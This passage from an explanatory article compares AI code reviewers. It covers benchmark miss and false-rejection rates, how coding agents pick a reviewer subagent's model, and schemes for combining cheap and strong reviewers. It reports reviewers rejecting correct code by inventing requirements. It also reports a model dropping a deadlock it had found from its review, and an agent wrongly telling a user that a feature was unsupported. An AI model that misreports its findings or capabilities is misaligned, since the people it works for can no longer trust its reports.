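With p = 10% and ρ = 0.1, any number of tests is worth at most about ten independent ones, which would find the bug 65% of the time. Fifty independent tests would find it more than 99% of the time. The reasoning is the same as for Kohli's panel of nine judges. Ma and colleagues confirmed on real problems that the detection rate flattens out below 100%. They also found that models' solutions easily passed tests written by the same model, so a generator's own tests are a poor check on its code.

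Using a language model to prepare an answer key can also introduce bias. In the benchmark by Pereira and colleagues, where the best systems caught about a third of the known defects, Claude Opus 4.5 removed defects that it classified as undetectable from the available information, though a human reviewer might have caught some of them. Opus 4.5 also wrote the reference comments, and the main judge was another Claude model, which may favour similar wording.

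### Planted bugs and natural ones

When researchers plant a bug, they know that it exists and where it is, but it may be easier to find than the bugs that survive in practice. Jin and Chen used more than 700 short Python tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy version. Most of the buggy versions were made by inserting a fault, such as a wrong operator or a missing step. When asked only for a verdict, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 2% to 10% of the buggy programs in the two larger sets of tasks. Yet Opus 5.5, a much newer model, accepted at least 45% of the wrong Django patches.

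The Django code is more complicated, but selection also matters because those patches had already passed tests that filtered out the errors that were easy to expose. Most teams also run tests before review, so the bugs that reach their reviewer are probably more like those in the Django patches than the planted ones. Some of the low miss rates on the planted bugs also come from models that rejected much of the code, both good and bad. Planted errors aren't always easy to find, since Song's reviewers found fewer than half of those in the Korean material.

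In *Sphinx*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to get more natural flaws by having a model write its own version of 2,250 real code changes. They compared each version with the one the project had merged and turned the differences into a checklist of points for a reviewer to raise. They also included 250 changes that needed no comment. The 25 existing models they tested, released between 2023 and 2025, scored between 15 and 34 out of 100.

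These flaws resemble what a coding model produces, but a different solution isn't necessarily worse. The checklists include items such as naming, and a reviewer that recognised an unusual solution as valid would lose points for not criticising it.

### Reviewers that reject correct code

Jin and Chen were mainly interested in the correct programs. They asked five models whether each program met its written requirement, using three prompts. The first asked only for a verdict, the second also asked for an explanation, and the third also asked for a corrected program if the verdict was no. The table shows the share of correct programs each model rejected in MBPP, the largest of the three sets of tasks.

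| Reviewer | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36% | 74% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 35% | 35% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59% | 56% | 62% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | 61% | 48% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 75% | 92% | 88% |

Asking GPT-4o to explain its verdict roughly doubled its false alarms. It accepted 19 buggy programs when asked only for a verdict and none when also asked for an explanation, but it rejected nearly 200 more correct programs, about ten for each extra bug caught. Asking for an explanation had a much smaller effect on Gemini and Sonnet, and it made Mistral more lenient. When also asked for a fix, all five models rejected a higher share of programs than when asked only for a verdict.

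In 48% of 4,190 mistaken rejections, the model's explanation claimed a logic error, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. In another 14%, the model invented a requirement. In most of the rest, it misread the requirement or reported a boundary error that wasn't there. It rarely complained about style or speed. Jin and Chen suggest that a team could reduce such mistakes by telling the reviewer to quote the requirement that the code violates and give an input that demonstrates the failure, but they didn't test this.

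Stronger models did not consistently reject correct code less often. Llama, the smallest model, had the highest rate, but Sonnet 4.5, probably the best programmer of the five, still rejected far more correct code than Gemini. In the Django test, Opus 5.5 rejected only two of the 35 correct patches at each effort level. Its true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 19%, but even 19% is well below most of the rates in the table. Opus 5.5 could run the code, and its instructions allowed it to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered. Either difference could explain the lower rate just as well as the use of a newer model.

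Some of the rejections counted as mistaken may also have been reasonable, because a short written requirement can have more than one sensible reading and the reference program follows only one. Jin and Chen acknowledge that their scoring penalises a model that chooses another reading.

They also built a filter that uses the reviewer's proposed fix to check its rejection of a program. The filter runs the original program and the fix on a set of tests, and overturns the rejection if the two behave alike or if only the original passes. This reduced GPT-4o's false alarm rate on MBPP from 89% to 40%, while the share of buggy programs it accepted rose by only 0.4 percentage points. But the tests included the benchmark's own, which were written to distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones. A team with weaker tests would probably see a smaller benefit and let more bugs through.

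### One comment or eight

Reviewers also differ in how much they report. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compared several review tools on a shared set of pull requests. Claude Code running Opus 4.6 or Qwen3.7-Max found 23% to 29% of the listed issues, but only 7% to 8% of the comments matched one, so a programmer would read about 13 comments for each match. With Opus 4.8, the same tool found 13% of the issues with a precision of 16%. Codex found 5% with a precision of 28%. Anyone who looked only at recall would conclude that the newer Opus was the worse reviewer, when it may simply have been more selective. (The paper's own tool came out best, as often happens in such comparisons.)

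The code-review company Greptile noticed a similar contrast. In *Models are worse at reviewing their own code* (Caridad, 2026), Codex with GPT-5.5 made one or two comments per review and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 made seven or eight. GPT-5.5 spent most of its effort confirming a few suspected problems. Opus read more broadly, and its comments included praise, warnings about future changes and problems that would matter only if the author had intended something else.

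Much of the difference between the two models probably comes from the tools they run in rather than the models themselves. In CRBugBench, where every model ran in the same tool with the same instructions, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both averaged two to three findings. Caridad also saw GPT-5.5 identify a deadlock, where parts of a program wait for each other forever, but leave it out of the review. When instructed to be thorough, it reported the deadlock. Caridad attributes the omission partly to OpenAI's instruction to keep review comments narrow.

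Caridad's main claim is that each model catches more serious bugs in the other's code. On 500 pull requests written with Claude Code, GPT-5.5 found 62% of the known serious bugs and Opus found 60%. On 500 written with Codex, Opus found 54% and GPT-5.5 found 51%. These gaps are small given that each reviewer missed at least 38% of the bugs in each set. Greptile gives no margin of error and sells a feature based on the result, so the data better justify running an independent test than changing reviewers.

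## Which model does the reviewing by default in coding agents

In the benchmarks above, researchers chose the reviewer models. Programmers who ask a coding agent to review a change often don't name a model, so the product's settings determine which one reviews it.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can review a change in the main conversation or hand it to a subagent, which works in its own context window with its own instructions and tools and sends back a report. To create a subagent, a programmer writes a short text file with a name, a description of when to use it and, optionally, a model. If nobody chooses a model, the subagent inherits the model of the conversation that started it. A programmer who has switched to Haiku, Anthropic's cheapest tier, therefore gets a Haiku review without asking for one.

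### Four places to choose a model in Claude Code

Several settings can override inheritance. According to Anthropic's documentation from late November 2026, Claude Code uses the first of these that applies:

1. the call, in which Claude can request a model when it starts the subagent
2. the subagent's definition file
3. an environment variable, which a user or company sets outside the conversation
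4. the model of the parent, meaning the conversation or subagent that started the new one

Claude can override the programmer's choice of model because the model requested in the call takes precedence over the one in the definition file. If a reviewer's file specifies Opus but Claude requests Sonnet when it starts the review, Sonnet does the review. A team can prevent this by setting another variable that makes Claude Code ignore the model choices in both calls and definition files, but simple searches then run on the same model as reviews.

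A family name such as "opus" doesn't always select the newest version. If the main conversation runs on Opus 4.7, a reviewer defined as "opus" does too. A team that wants Opus 5.5 to check Opus 4.7's code has to put the full model name in the reviewer's file.

### A Haiku reviewer starts Haiku helpers

Subagents can start their own subagents, by default up to three layers below the main conversation. A nested subagent inherits its model from the subagent that started it. In Anthropic's example, the main conversation runs on Opus and starts a reviewer on Haiku. Any subagents the reviewer starts, including Claude Code's built-in ones for searching code, planning and general tasks, also run on Haiku unless a setting specifies otherwise.

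Anthropic suggests nesting for a reviewer that starts a separate verifier for each finding. In the example, Haiku would then check Haiku's findings. If the code has 100 defects, the reviewer reports 50, and the verifiers wrongly dismiss 10 of those, the programmer hears about 40.

Moving the verifiers to Opus might recover most of the 10 and remove more false alarms, but it wouldn't help with the 50 defects the reviewer never reported. If a team can afford Opus for only one of these jobs and worries mainly about missed defects, it should probably use Opus for the first reading.

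### Effort levels and blocked models

A subagent inherits the main conversation's extended thinking setting, and Claude Code offers no way to change this for a single subagent. It inherits the effort level the user chose for the session only if it runs on the same model as the main conversation. For a subagent on another model, the user has to set the effort level in the definition file or ask for it when requesting the review.

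Someone who works in Opus at high effort and moves reviews to Haiku may therefore also lower the effort without noticing. Lowering the effort could do more harm than switching to the cheaper model, as it did in Shen and colleagues' Django test when Haiku 5.5 ran at low effort.

Companies can also restrict which models their staff use. If the company blocks a subagent's model, Claude Code tries these replacements in order:

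- the newest permitted version in the same family, if the definition gave only a family name and the provider supports the substitution
- the model in the environment variable
- the parent's model

A programmer might write code with Sonnet and define a reviewer on Opus at a company that blocks every version of Opus. If no environment variable is set, Sonnet then reviews its own code. Claude Code shows a warning that names both models, but Anthropic describes this warning only for subagents that the main conversation starts in an interactive session. A nested verifier or a review in an automated pipeline might change models unnoticed.

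The /tasks command lists the model each subagent is using and any effort level set for it. A completed background subagent stays on the list for only 30 seconds, so the user has to check during the review or just after it.

### Codex gives the definition priority over the call

OpenAI's Codex also uses inheritance. A subagent takes its model and reasoning effort from its parent unless someone sets them, according to OpenAI's documentation from summer 2026. The order of the other settings differs from Claude Code's.

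| Priority | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Model in the call | Subagent's definition file |
| Second | Subagent's definition file | Model in the call |
| Third | Environment variable | Default in the settings file |
| Lowest | Parent's model | Parent's model |

Naming a model in a reviewer's file is more reliable in Codex, because the main model can't override that choice when it calls the reviewer.

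Codex also has a /review command. According to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, the current session's model does the review unless an optional setting specifies another model. OpenAI's sample configuration from September 2026 keeps that default.

*Sub-Agent Model Routing in Multi-Agent V2* (Vaughan, 2026) explains why choosing a model in the call often failed that summer. GPT-5.6 comes in three tiers, Sol (the strongest), Terra, and Luna (the cheapest). By default, Codex didn't show the main model the option to choose a subagent's model. When a user asked Sol to start a subagent on Terra, Sol replied that Codex didn't support this, although the underlying software did. Asking an agent which models it can use is therefore not a reliable way to find out.

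Users in *Codex cli can no longer spawn subagents with specific models or reasoning* reported the same problem after GPT-5.6 arrived. Vaughan cites a session in which a Sol conversation started seven subagents, also running Sol, and used 380.9 million tokens. Setting a default model in the settings file, or naming one in the subagent's definition file, avoids the problem.

OpenAI's sample reviewer runs on Terra at high effort. OpenAI advises high effort for reviewers, but it recommends Terra for work where speed matters more than depth, and its main GPT-5.6 model for demanding tasks that include verification. A programmer who codes with Sol and copies the sample gets a reviewer less capable than Sol, perhaps unintentionally.

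### Cursor's rule depends on the subagent and the price plan

Cursor is a code editor that offers models from several developers. In *Did something change with subagents in the last day or two?*, a thread on Cursor's forum, staff say that ordinary subagents inherit the parent's model, while the Explore subagent, which searches code, uses Cursor's own Composer models. But a staff answer in *Subagents are spawned with old models (opus 4.5, sonnet 4.5)* describes Explore as inheriting the parent's model too.

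Pricing plans may explain some of the difference. According to *Cursor subagent default model*, built-in subagents on free and older plans use Composer unless the user turns on a more expensive mode, in which they use the main agent's model.

Setting a specific model for a reviewer keeps it from changing with the default, but can also leave an old model reviewing the work of a much newer one. In the case Marcin_Miler complained about, the main conversation ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but some subagents ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 because their definition files named those models.

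Cursor has also ignored users' choices. In *Subagent not using my designated one*, a user chose GPT-5.4 Mini for searches and got GPT-5.5. In *Parent agent overrides subagent model settings*, the user chose Composer 2.5, but the parent agent requested Claude Opus 4.6. In *Wrong subagent model chosen automatically*, a session on xAI's Grok 4.5 started its search subagents on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Cursor's staff confirmed that all three were known problems.

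In each of these cases, Cursor used a more expensive model than the user wanted, which the user could see on the bill. Users would be less likely to notice and report a switch to a cheaper reviewer, because it would lower the bill.

### What each arrangement changes

A new Claude Code subagent doesn't see the earlier conversation or the files that Claude has read. It normally receives the project's standing instructions and a message from Claude describing the task. Claude writes this message even when the user picks the reviewer by name. If Claude also wrote the code, it can pass on a mistaken assumption in the message.

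A fork is a subagent that receives the whole conversation and runs on the same model. It costs less than a new subagent that needs the same background, because Claude Code can reuse text it has already processed. But its review is close to a same-session review. Recent versions of Claude Code let Claude start forks on its own unless the user turns this off, so a programmer who wants a fresh review should ask for a specific reviewer. Asking a finished reviewer to look again doesn't give a fresh review either, because the reviewer resumes with its earlier conversation.

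Claude Code's own review command, /code-review, now runs as a subagent with a separate context window, as Anthropic announced in its release notes.

Codex subagents may inherit the parent agent's context instead of starting fresh. Vaughan reports that they receive the parent's full conversation history by default, and that a subagent started this way can't be given a different model in the call. A user in *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context* examined the source code and found the same default, although the copied history omits some material, such as the parent's reasoning and tool use.

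Another user in that thread compared two computers with similar settings. The one that started 360 subagents from a long conversation used 2.6 times as many tokens as the one that started 352 from a new session. This wasn't a controlled test, but the default would explain the difference. A user who wants a fresh reviewer can tell Codex to start it without any history.

The table compares the reviewer in each arrangement with the model that wrote the code. In the last row, the main model reviews code that a cheaper subagent wrote, which reverses the usual roles.

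| Arrangement | Reviewer's capability | Freshness | Difference of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork of the conversation | Same | None | None |
| Inherited subagent without the history | Same at equal effort | Fresh, apart from the task message | None |
| Subagent on a cheaper model | Usually lower | Fresh if it doesn't get the history | Different model, usually the same family |
| Reviewer from another developer | Higher, similar or lower | Fresh if it doesn't get the history | Different family |
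| Main model reviewing a cheaper subagent's code | Usually higher | Partial, because it knows the plan but not all the subagent's work | Different model, usually the same family |

In Claude Code, a reviewer with no model specified normally falls in the second row. It is as capable as the author and doesn't see the conversation, but it is likely to be wrong about the same things as the author.

### Defaults that changed within fourteen months

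The model behind Claude Code's Explore subagent has changed at least once since October 2025. That month, Claude Code's product manager, Catherine Wu, said that Explore now ran on Haiku 4.5 (quoted in Willison, 2025). In its release notes for 29 June to 3 July 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Explore would inherit the main conversation's model, up to Opus.

By late November, when a session used Fable, Anthropic's tier above Opus, Explore ran on Opus for subscribers and people with an Anthropic account. It stayed on Fable for those who connected through services such as Amazon Bedrock.

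Explore searches for code and doesn't judge it, but a review can depend on what it finds. If a change to a function breaks code that uses it, and Explore misses that code, the reviewer may never read it.

Anthropic also changed the order in which Claude Code applies its settings, so the same settings can now produce the opposite result. The environment variable came first in *创建自定义 subagents*, an earlier Chinese edition of the documentation.

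| Environment variable | Reviewer's definition file | Earlier rule | Rule in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Haiku | Opus reviews | Haiku reviews |
| Haiku | Opus | Haiku reviews | Opus reviews |

A company that set the variable to Opus to guarantee strong reviews would have lost that guarantee in any project whose reviewer file specifies Haiku. (Under both rules, a model in the call would override the file.)

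On 14 January 2026, OpenAI also switched Codex's /review command from using a fixed model to inheriting the session's model and reasoning effort. *Agent IDE*, a modified copy of the Codex source code, contains the record of that change.

The rule for Codex subagents was less clear. OpenAI's *Subagents*, written when GPT-5.5 was the recommended model, said that Codex could choose a subagent's model itself, such as GPT-5.4 mini for a quick scan. But in June 2026 another OpenAI page said that a subagent uses its parent's model if its definition file doesn't name one. The later documentation gives only this inheritance rule.

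An advantage of inheritance is that upgrading the main model also upgrades the reviewer. But the reviewer also gets the new model's blind spots, and switching to a cheaper model for routine coding weakens the review too.

### Where programmers put the strong model

The main argument against inheritance is that it increases usage. *Feature request* describes using Codex subagents for search, implementation, validation and review. When they inherit a high effort setting, even looking something up in the documentation can use much more of the allowance than expected. *Feature request* still proposes inheritance as the default, but with a way to set the model and effort for each subagent.

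Vaughan recommends Sol for planning, Luna for searching, and Terra for both writing and reviewing, with the reviewer at high reasoning effort and the writer at medium. He estimates that this can cut the cost of subagents by 60% to 80% compared with using Sol throughout, but he doesn't measure the effect on quality.

A cheap model is easier to justify for searching than for reviewing, because the main model will often detect a wrong file when it tries to use it, while a review that misses a defect looks the same as a review of sound code. Some search errors are also hard to detect, such as when Explore overlooks a relevant file, but a reviewer can sometimes find the missed file.

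In July 2026, the programmer Simon Willison tried a Claude Code setup that kept review on the strongest model. He told Claude, running on Fable, to choose a suitable cheaper model for each coding task and run it in a subagent, but he didn't mention review (Willison, 2026). Claude saved the instruction as a note and added that Sonnet should do substantial coding and Haiku trivial edits, while design, auditing and other work that needs judgement would stay with the main model. The main model would also review each result before committing it.

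Results from Khullar and colleagues and from Zhou and colleagues suggest that errors should be easier to catch when the main model reviews code that a different, weaker model wrote.

But a weaker generator makes more errors. The main model also wrote the coding subagent's instructions, and it may not catch mistakes in them. Willison reported that the arrangement seemed to work well and that he was using up his Fable allowance more slowly, but he didn't count defects.

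### No measurement of what a default lets through

No one appears to have published a measurement of how many defects reviewers miss because of a default model. Product documentation and user reports discuss cost, speed and control. The studies in earlier sections can show how much two reviewers differ, but the effect of a default also depends on how many people keep it.

Suppose a product changed its default reviewer from Opus 5.5 to Haiku 5.5, and 80% of users kept the default. If all users together produced 1,000 wrong patches like the ones in the Django test, spread evenly among them, the change would affect 800. With both reviewers at high effort, about 44 more wrong patches would get through, though this estimate rests on a small difference that could be due to chance. If Haiku ran at low effort instead, the increase would be about 260.

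Companies that sell coding agents could measure the effect of the default reviewer model directly. They could randomly assign one of two models to consenting teams that haven't chosen a reviewer, keep the effort level the same, and count the bugs later found in changes the reviewer passed. They would also need to record which model actually ran, since an individual call, a company restriction or a software fault can override the assignment.

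## Cheap reviewers, alone, combined or backed by a strong one

A team that chooses its own reviewer has to decide how much catching another defect is worth. Suppose a cheap reviewer costs $1 per change and catches 40% of defects, while a strong one costs $20, about what Anthropic charges, and catches 60%. If 100 of 1,000 changes are defective, the strong reviewer costs $19,000 more and catches 20 more defects, or $950 per additional defect. Leaving false alarms aside, the strong reviewer is worth its price only if a missed defect does more than $950 of damage on average.

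If only 10 of the 1,000 changes are defective, each extra defect costs $9,500 to catch. A strong reviewer is therefore easiest to justify for code that often has defects or whose defects do a lot of harm. For other code, a team might do better by combining several cheap reviewers, using a strong one only for doubtful cases, or using an ordinary program for part of the checking.

### How Weaver rates reviewers without an answer key

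Cheap reviewers vary widely in reliability, so a simple vote lets poor reviewers outvote good ones. Weighting the votes solves this, but finding the right weights normally takes many labelled examples. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Weaver, which estimates the weights mainly from how often the reviewers agree.

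A generator writes 100 answers to each question, and as many as 33 reviewers score every answer. Some reviewers are language models that give a yes-or-no verdict. Others are reward models, which developers train to give a response a numerical score. Weaver then works in five steps:

1. It puts all the scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and converts them into accept or reject.
2. It drops reviewers whose share of acceptances is implausibly high or low, given how common correct answers are.
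3. It estimates p, the share of all answers that are correct, from a small labelled sample.
4. It estimates how often each reviewer accepts correct answers and wrong ones.
5. It combines the verdicts on each answer into a probability that the answer is correct, and picks the answer with the highest probability.

The labelled sample covers about 1% of the questions, or 5 to 10 of them, and also helps set the cut-off in the first step.

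The fourth step needs no labels beyond the estimate of p, but it relies on a strong assumption. Among correct answers, one reviewer's verdict must reveal nothing about another's, and the same must hold among wrong answers. Two reviewers then agree more often than chance only because both can partly tell right from wrong. If reviewer i accepts a share tᵢ of the correct answers and fᵢ of the wrong ones, the assumption implies that

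P(i and j both accept) − P(i accepts) × P(j accepts) = p(1 − p)(tᵢ − fᵢ)(tⱼ − fⱼ)

Three reviewers are enough to solve this. Suppose half the answers are correct, and reviewers A, B and C accept 60%, 60% and 50% of all answers.

| Pair | Both accept | Expected by chance | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 42% | 36% | 6 points |
| A and C | 33% | 30% | 3 points |
| B and C | 32% | 30% | 2 points |

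For A, t − f is √(0.06 × 0.03 ÷ 0.02 ÷ 0.25) = 0.6. Since A accepts 60% of all answers, it must accept 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. The same method gives 80% and 40% for B, and 60% and 40% for C. Weaver uses many more pairs and computes the rates that best fit all of them. The method also needs most reviewers to be better than chance, because the agreement pattern would be identical if all three were reliably wrong.

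Now suppose B and C accept an answer and A rejects it. The odds that it is correct start at 1 to 1. B's verdict multiplies them by 0.8 ÷ 0.4, C's by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 and A's by 0.1 ÷ 0.7. The final odds are 3 to 7, so the answer has a 30% probability of being correct, even though a majority vote would have accepted it.

### An 8B system close to an unreviewed 70B model

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested Weaver on mathematics problems, difficult science questions and two sets of questions on academic subjects. The table shows average accuracy at two model sizes. The smaller system used only reviewers with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the larger one used reviewers with up to 72 billion.

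| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 47.2% | 68.4% |
| Most common of 100 answers | 57.2% | 71.6% |
| Weaver's choice from 100 answers | 70.0% | 87.7% |
| At least one of 100 answers correct | 97.4% | 91.9% |

The 8B system came within 1.6 points of the 70B model's majority vote and beat it on two of the four sets, but the 70B model had no reviewers in that comparison. With its own reviewers, the 70B model was nearly 18 points ahead of the 8B system. The result is therefore better evidence for adding cheap reviewers to a cheap generator than for replacing strong reviewers with cheap ones.

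The last row shows how much better a perfect reviewer would have done. Weaver at 70B was about 4 points short of it, and the 8B system was 27 points short. Part of the larger gap probably comes from guessing, because three of the four sets are multiple-choice and a weak model that guesses 100 times will usually pick the right option at least once.

Much of Weaver's gain depends on dropping the right reviewers. At 70B, Saad-Falcon and colleagues averaged 79.4% when they kept every reviewer and 85.2% with the best single rule for dropping them. On the science questions, dropping reviewers that accepted or rejected nearly everything raised accuracy from 52.0% to 72.7%. The best rule differed between sets of questions, so a team with a new kind of task would have to find out which rule suits it.

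Each reviewer is cheap to run, but having 33 of them read 100 answers takes 3,300 reviews per question. To avoid this, Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a model with 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's combined score. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and added 0.57% to the compute used to write the answers. However, they trained it on 80% of the questions in each set and tested it on the rest, so a team would first have to run the full group of reviewers on its own work to produce training data.

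Weaver's task is also easier in one respect than code review. It only has to rank 100 answers and returns one even if all of them are wrong, while a code reviewer has to decide whether a single change is good enough. None of the four sets is a programming test.

### When reviewers share a blind spot

Weaver's calculation treats excess agreement as a sign of reliability, so shared errors distort it. In the example above, B and C would jointly accept 16% of the wrong answers if their errors were independent. If they come from the same family and jointly accept 24% instead, with their individual rates unchanged, their excess agreement rises from 2 points to 6. The estimate of t − f rises from 0.4 to 0.69 for B and falls from 0.6 to 0.35 for A. B now seems the best of the three, although no reviewer's accuracy has changed. With 33 reviewers, one such pair matters less, but a large group with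 the same blind spot could have a similar effect.

Shared errors also make the combined probability too extreme. Suppose ten reviewers each accept correct answers twice as often as wrong ones, and all ten accept an answer that had even odds of being correct. The calculation then gives odds of 1,024 to 1 that the answer is correct, a probability of 99.9%. But if the ten always give the same verdict, they provide no more evidence than one reviewer, and the true probability is 67%. This overestimate may do little harm when a system only ranks answers, but it matters a great deal when a team uses the probability to decide whether a change needs further review.

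Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that adding reviewers improved accuracy by up to 8.5% over the best single reviewer, but with diminishing returns. They attribute the diminishing returns to reviewers sharing the same biases on hard questions. The average correlation between two reviewers' scores was only about 0.03. This may mean that the group was varied, but it may also mean that many of the reviewers were poor, because two good reviewers would both recognise correct answers and so should agree more than that.

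Combining different models still helped more than asking one model repeatedly. On the science questions, the best single judge picked a correct answer 61.1% of the time. Combining its scores from five different prompts lowered that to 57.2%, while combining scores from the five most accurate judges raised it to 65.2%. A team without an answer key couldn't have chosen those five judges as well.

### Calling the strong reviewer only when the cheap one is unsure

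A team can also use one cheap reviewer and pay for a strong one only when the strong one is likely to change the decision. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) work out when that is. The cheap reviewer gives each answer a score w from 0 to 1. The system then accepts the answer, rejects it, or calls the strong reviewer and follows its verdict.

Whether this saves money depends on how calibrated and how sharp the cheap reviewer's scores are. The scores are calibrated if they match the answers' real chances of being correct, so that 80% of the answers scored at 0.8 are correct. They are sharp if they are usually close to 0 or 1. A reviewer that gives every answer 0.8, when 80% of all answers are correct, is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which ones to check.

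Let a strong check have a loss of 1, a wrong acceptance a loss of a, and a wrong rejection a loss of b. (Kiyani and colleagues derive a and b from penalties on the two error rates, dividing the wrong-acceptance penalty by the share of answers that are wrong and the wrong-rejection penalty by the share that are correct.) If the scores are calibrated, w is the probability that an answer is correct, so accepting it has an expected loss of a × (1 − w) and rejecting it has an expected loss of b × w. The system should accept, reject or run the strong check, whichever has the lowest expected loss. The table uses a loss of 5 for both errors.

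| Cheap score | Accept | Reject | Strong check | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 4.75 | 1 | Accept |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | Call the strong reviewer |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Reject |

The system therefore rejects answers that score below 1/b (0.2 here), accepts those that score above 1 − 1/a (0.8 here), and sends the rest to the strong reviewer. If both weights are below 2, the strong reviewer is never worth calling, because at every score either accepting or rejecting has a lower expected loss than the check.

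Realistic costs for code can push the upper threshold very high. Suppose a strong review costs $20, a missed defect costs $2,000 and wrongly blocking a change costs $60 of a programmer's time. Then a is 100 and b is 3, so the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.99. A change that scores 0.95 now needs a strong review, and the cheap reviewer can approve changes alone only if its scores at the top of the scale are accurate to within about a percentage point. A team would need hundreds of examples with known outcomes to confirm that accuracy.

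Using the strong reviewer selectively can still be much cheaper than using it for everything. The table covers the 1,000 changes from the start of the section, assuming that the cheap reviewer refers 300 of them to the strong one and that this catches 15 of the 20 extra defects.

| Arrangement | Cost of review | Defects caught (of 100) | Cost per extra defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap reviewer only | $1,000 | 40 | |
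| Cheap reviewer, with 300 changes referred | $7,000 | 55 | $400 |
| Strong reviewer only | $20,000 | 60 | $2,600 |

Each figure in the last column compares an arrangement with the one above it. With these numbers, referring doubtful changes to the strong reviewer is the best choice if a missed defect costs between $400 and $2,600. If a missed defect costs more than that, it is better to have the strong reviewer read every change.

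### Subtle defects that the cheap reviewer is sure about

The policy is weakest when the cheap reviewer is confident and wrong. Suppose 1,000 changes have no obvious omissions and each scores 0.95. If the scores are calibrated, 50 of the changes are defective. With a missed defect weighted as heavily as 5 strong checks, accepting all 1,000 changes gives a loss of 250, compared with 1,000 for strong checks on every change. But if 300 of the changes lack a permission check that the cheap reviewer doesn't know the project requires, the loss from accepting all 1,000 is 1,500, and strong checks would have given a lower loss. The system still accepts them all because every score is above 0.8, so the strong reviewer sees none of the 300 defects.

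This kind of failure is likely. Zhou and colleagues found that strong generators leave fewer visible mistakes in their wrong answers, and omissions leave nothing in the text to notice. A cheap reviewer may therefore be most confident in its judgment of the defects that most need a second opinion.

Kiyani and colleagues guard against this by sending a small random share of the confident cases to the strong reviewer. If the share is 5%, the strong reviewer reads 50 of the 1,000 changes and finds about 15 defects, instead of the two or three expected from the scores.

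The algorithm uses these results to move the thresholds. The user sets a target, such as accepting at most 5% of wrong answers. When a strong check finds a wrong answer, the upper threshold rises by a large step if the answer scored above it and falls by a small step if it scored below. The steps cancel out on average when 5% of wrong answers score above the threshold. Results from random checks count for more because each one stands for many similar unchecked answers. A second target limits wrongly rejected answers, so a team that fears missed defects more than false alarms can set the two differently.

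The algorithm guarantees that the error rate stays below the target plus a margin that shrinks as wrong answers accumulate, even if the cheap reviewer is poorly calibrated or new work doesn't resemble old work. But with 5% random checks, a step size of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the margin is about 51 percentage points after 1,000 wrong answers and about 4 points after 100,000. Most teams will never see that many defects, so they would depend on the algorithm doing much better than its guarantee.

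The guarantee also covers only the average over all the work. If 95 of 100 defects are obvious and 5 are subtle, a system that catches every obvious defect and accepts every subtle one meets a 5% target. Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge that their policy uses only the score, not the task or answer. Setting separate targets for, say, security code would help, but there would be fewer defects to learn from for each target.

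### Fewer strong checks on Sudoku and mathematics

In the experiments, GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and DeepSeek-Chat was the cheap reviewer. With targets of 5%, the final error rates were between 4.3% and 5.4%, far closer to the target than the guarantee requires. But Kiyani and colleagues used different step sizes and starting thresholds for different tasks and targets, so a new user may need some trial and error to do as well.

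One task was four-by-four Sudoku, where the reviewers checked each move. The table shows the results when the two error targets were the same.

| Arrangement | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Strong check of every move | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Targets of 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Targets of 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Targets of 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Targets of 30% | 34.5% | 0.68 |
| Cheap reviewer only | 33.6% | 0 |

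About two strong checks per puzzle gave most of the benefit of checking every move. The reduction in strong checks was smaller on the hardest mathematics problems, where the system reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8 when it checked everything.

The difference comes from sharpness, the average distance of the cheap reviewer's scores from 0.5. Sharpness was 0.467 on easy mathematics problems and 0.358 on hard ones, out of a maximum of 0.5. The cheap reviewer was unsure more often on hard problems, which left more for the strong reviewer to do.

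On the easy problems, the cheap reviewers' scores separated correct answers from wrong ones fairly well, but they were poorly calibrated, with many correct answers scored too low. Their mean squared error was 0.089. Since 92.2% of the answers were correct, giving every answer a score of 0.922 would have produced an error of only 0.072. A team that trusted the reviewers' scores when setting fixed thresholds would have rejected too much good work.

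A larger problem with applying the results to code is that the strong check could hardly be wrong. It had the correct answers, which a strong reviewer of real code does not have. In the mathematics task, GPT-4o compared the final answer with the answer key, and in Sudoku, a program compared each move with the solution.

Suppose a cheap reviewer rejects 30 of 100 defective changes, accepts 15 and refers 55 to a strong reviewer. If the strong reviewer catches every defective change referred to it, only the 15 get through. If it misses 45% of them, as Opus 5.5 did with the wrong Django patches, about 25 more get through, for a total of about 40. Referral may help least on the hardest cases, since weak and strong reviewers performed alike on them in Zhou and colleagues' study.

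### Checking equations in 25 milliseconds

A program can test some claims without a model's judgement, such as whether two sides of an equation are equal, and it won't make the same mistakes as the generator. In *Catch It Where It Happens*, Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026) check equations while the model is still writing its solution. Their program picks out each completed equation, substitutes sample numbers for the variables and compares the two sides. The check takes about 22 to 25 milliseconds and runs on an ordinary processor, so it doesn't use the graphics chips the model needs.

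If the sides differ, the system stops the model, deletes anything it wrote after the faulty line and adds a short note. The note marks the line as wrong and gives the two values that should have matched, but not the correct step. The model then continues from there. The system interrupts it at most three times per question.

The researchers tested three open models on 2,700 symbolic mathematics problems, with five attempts at each.

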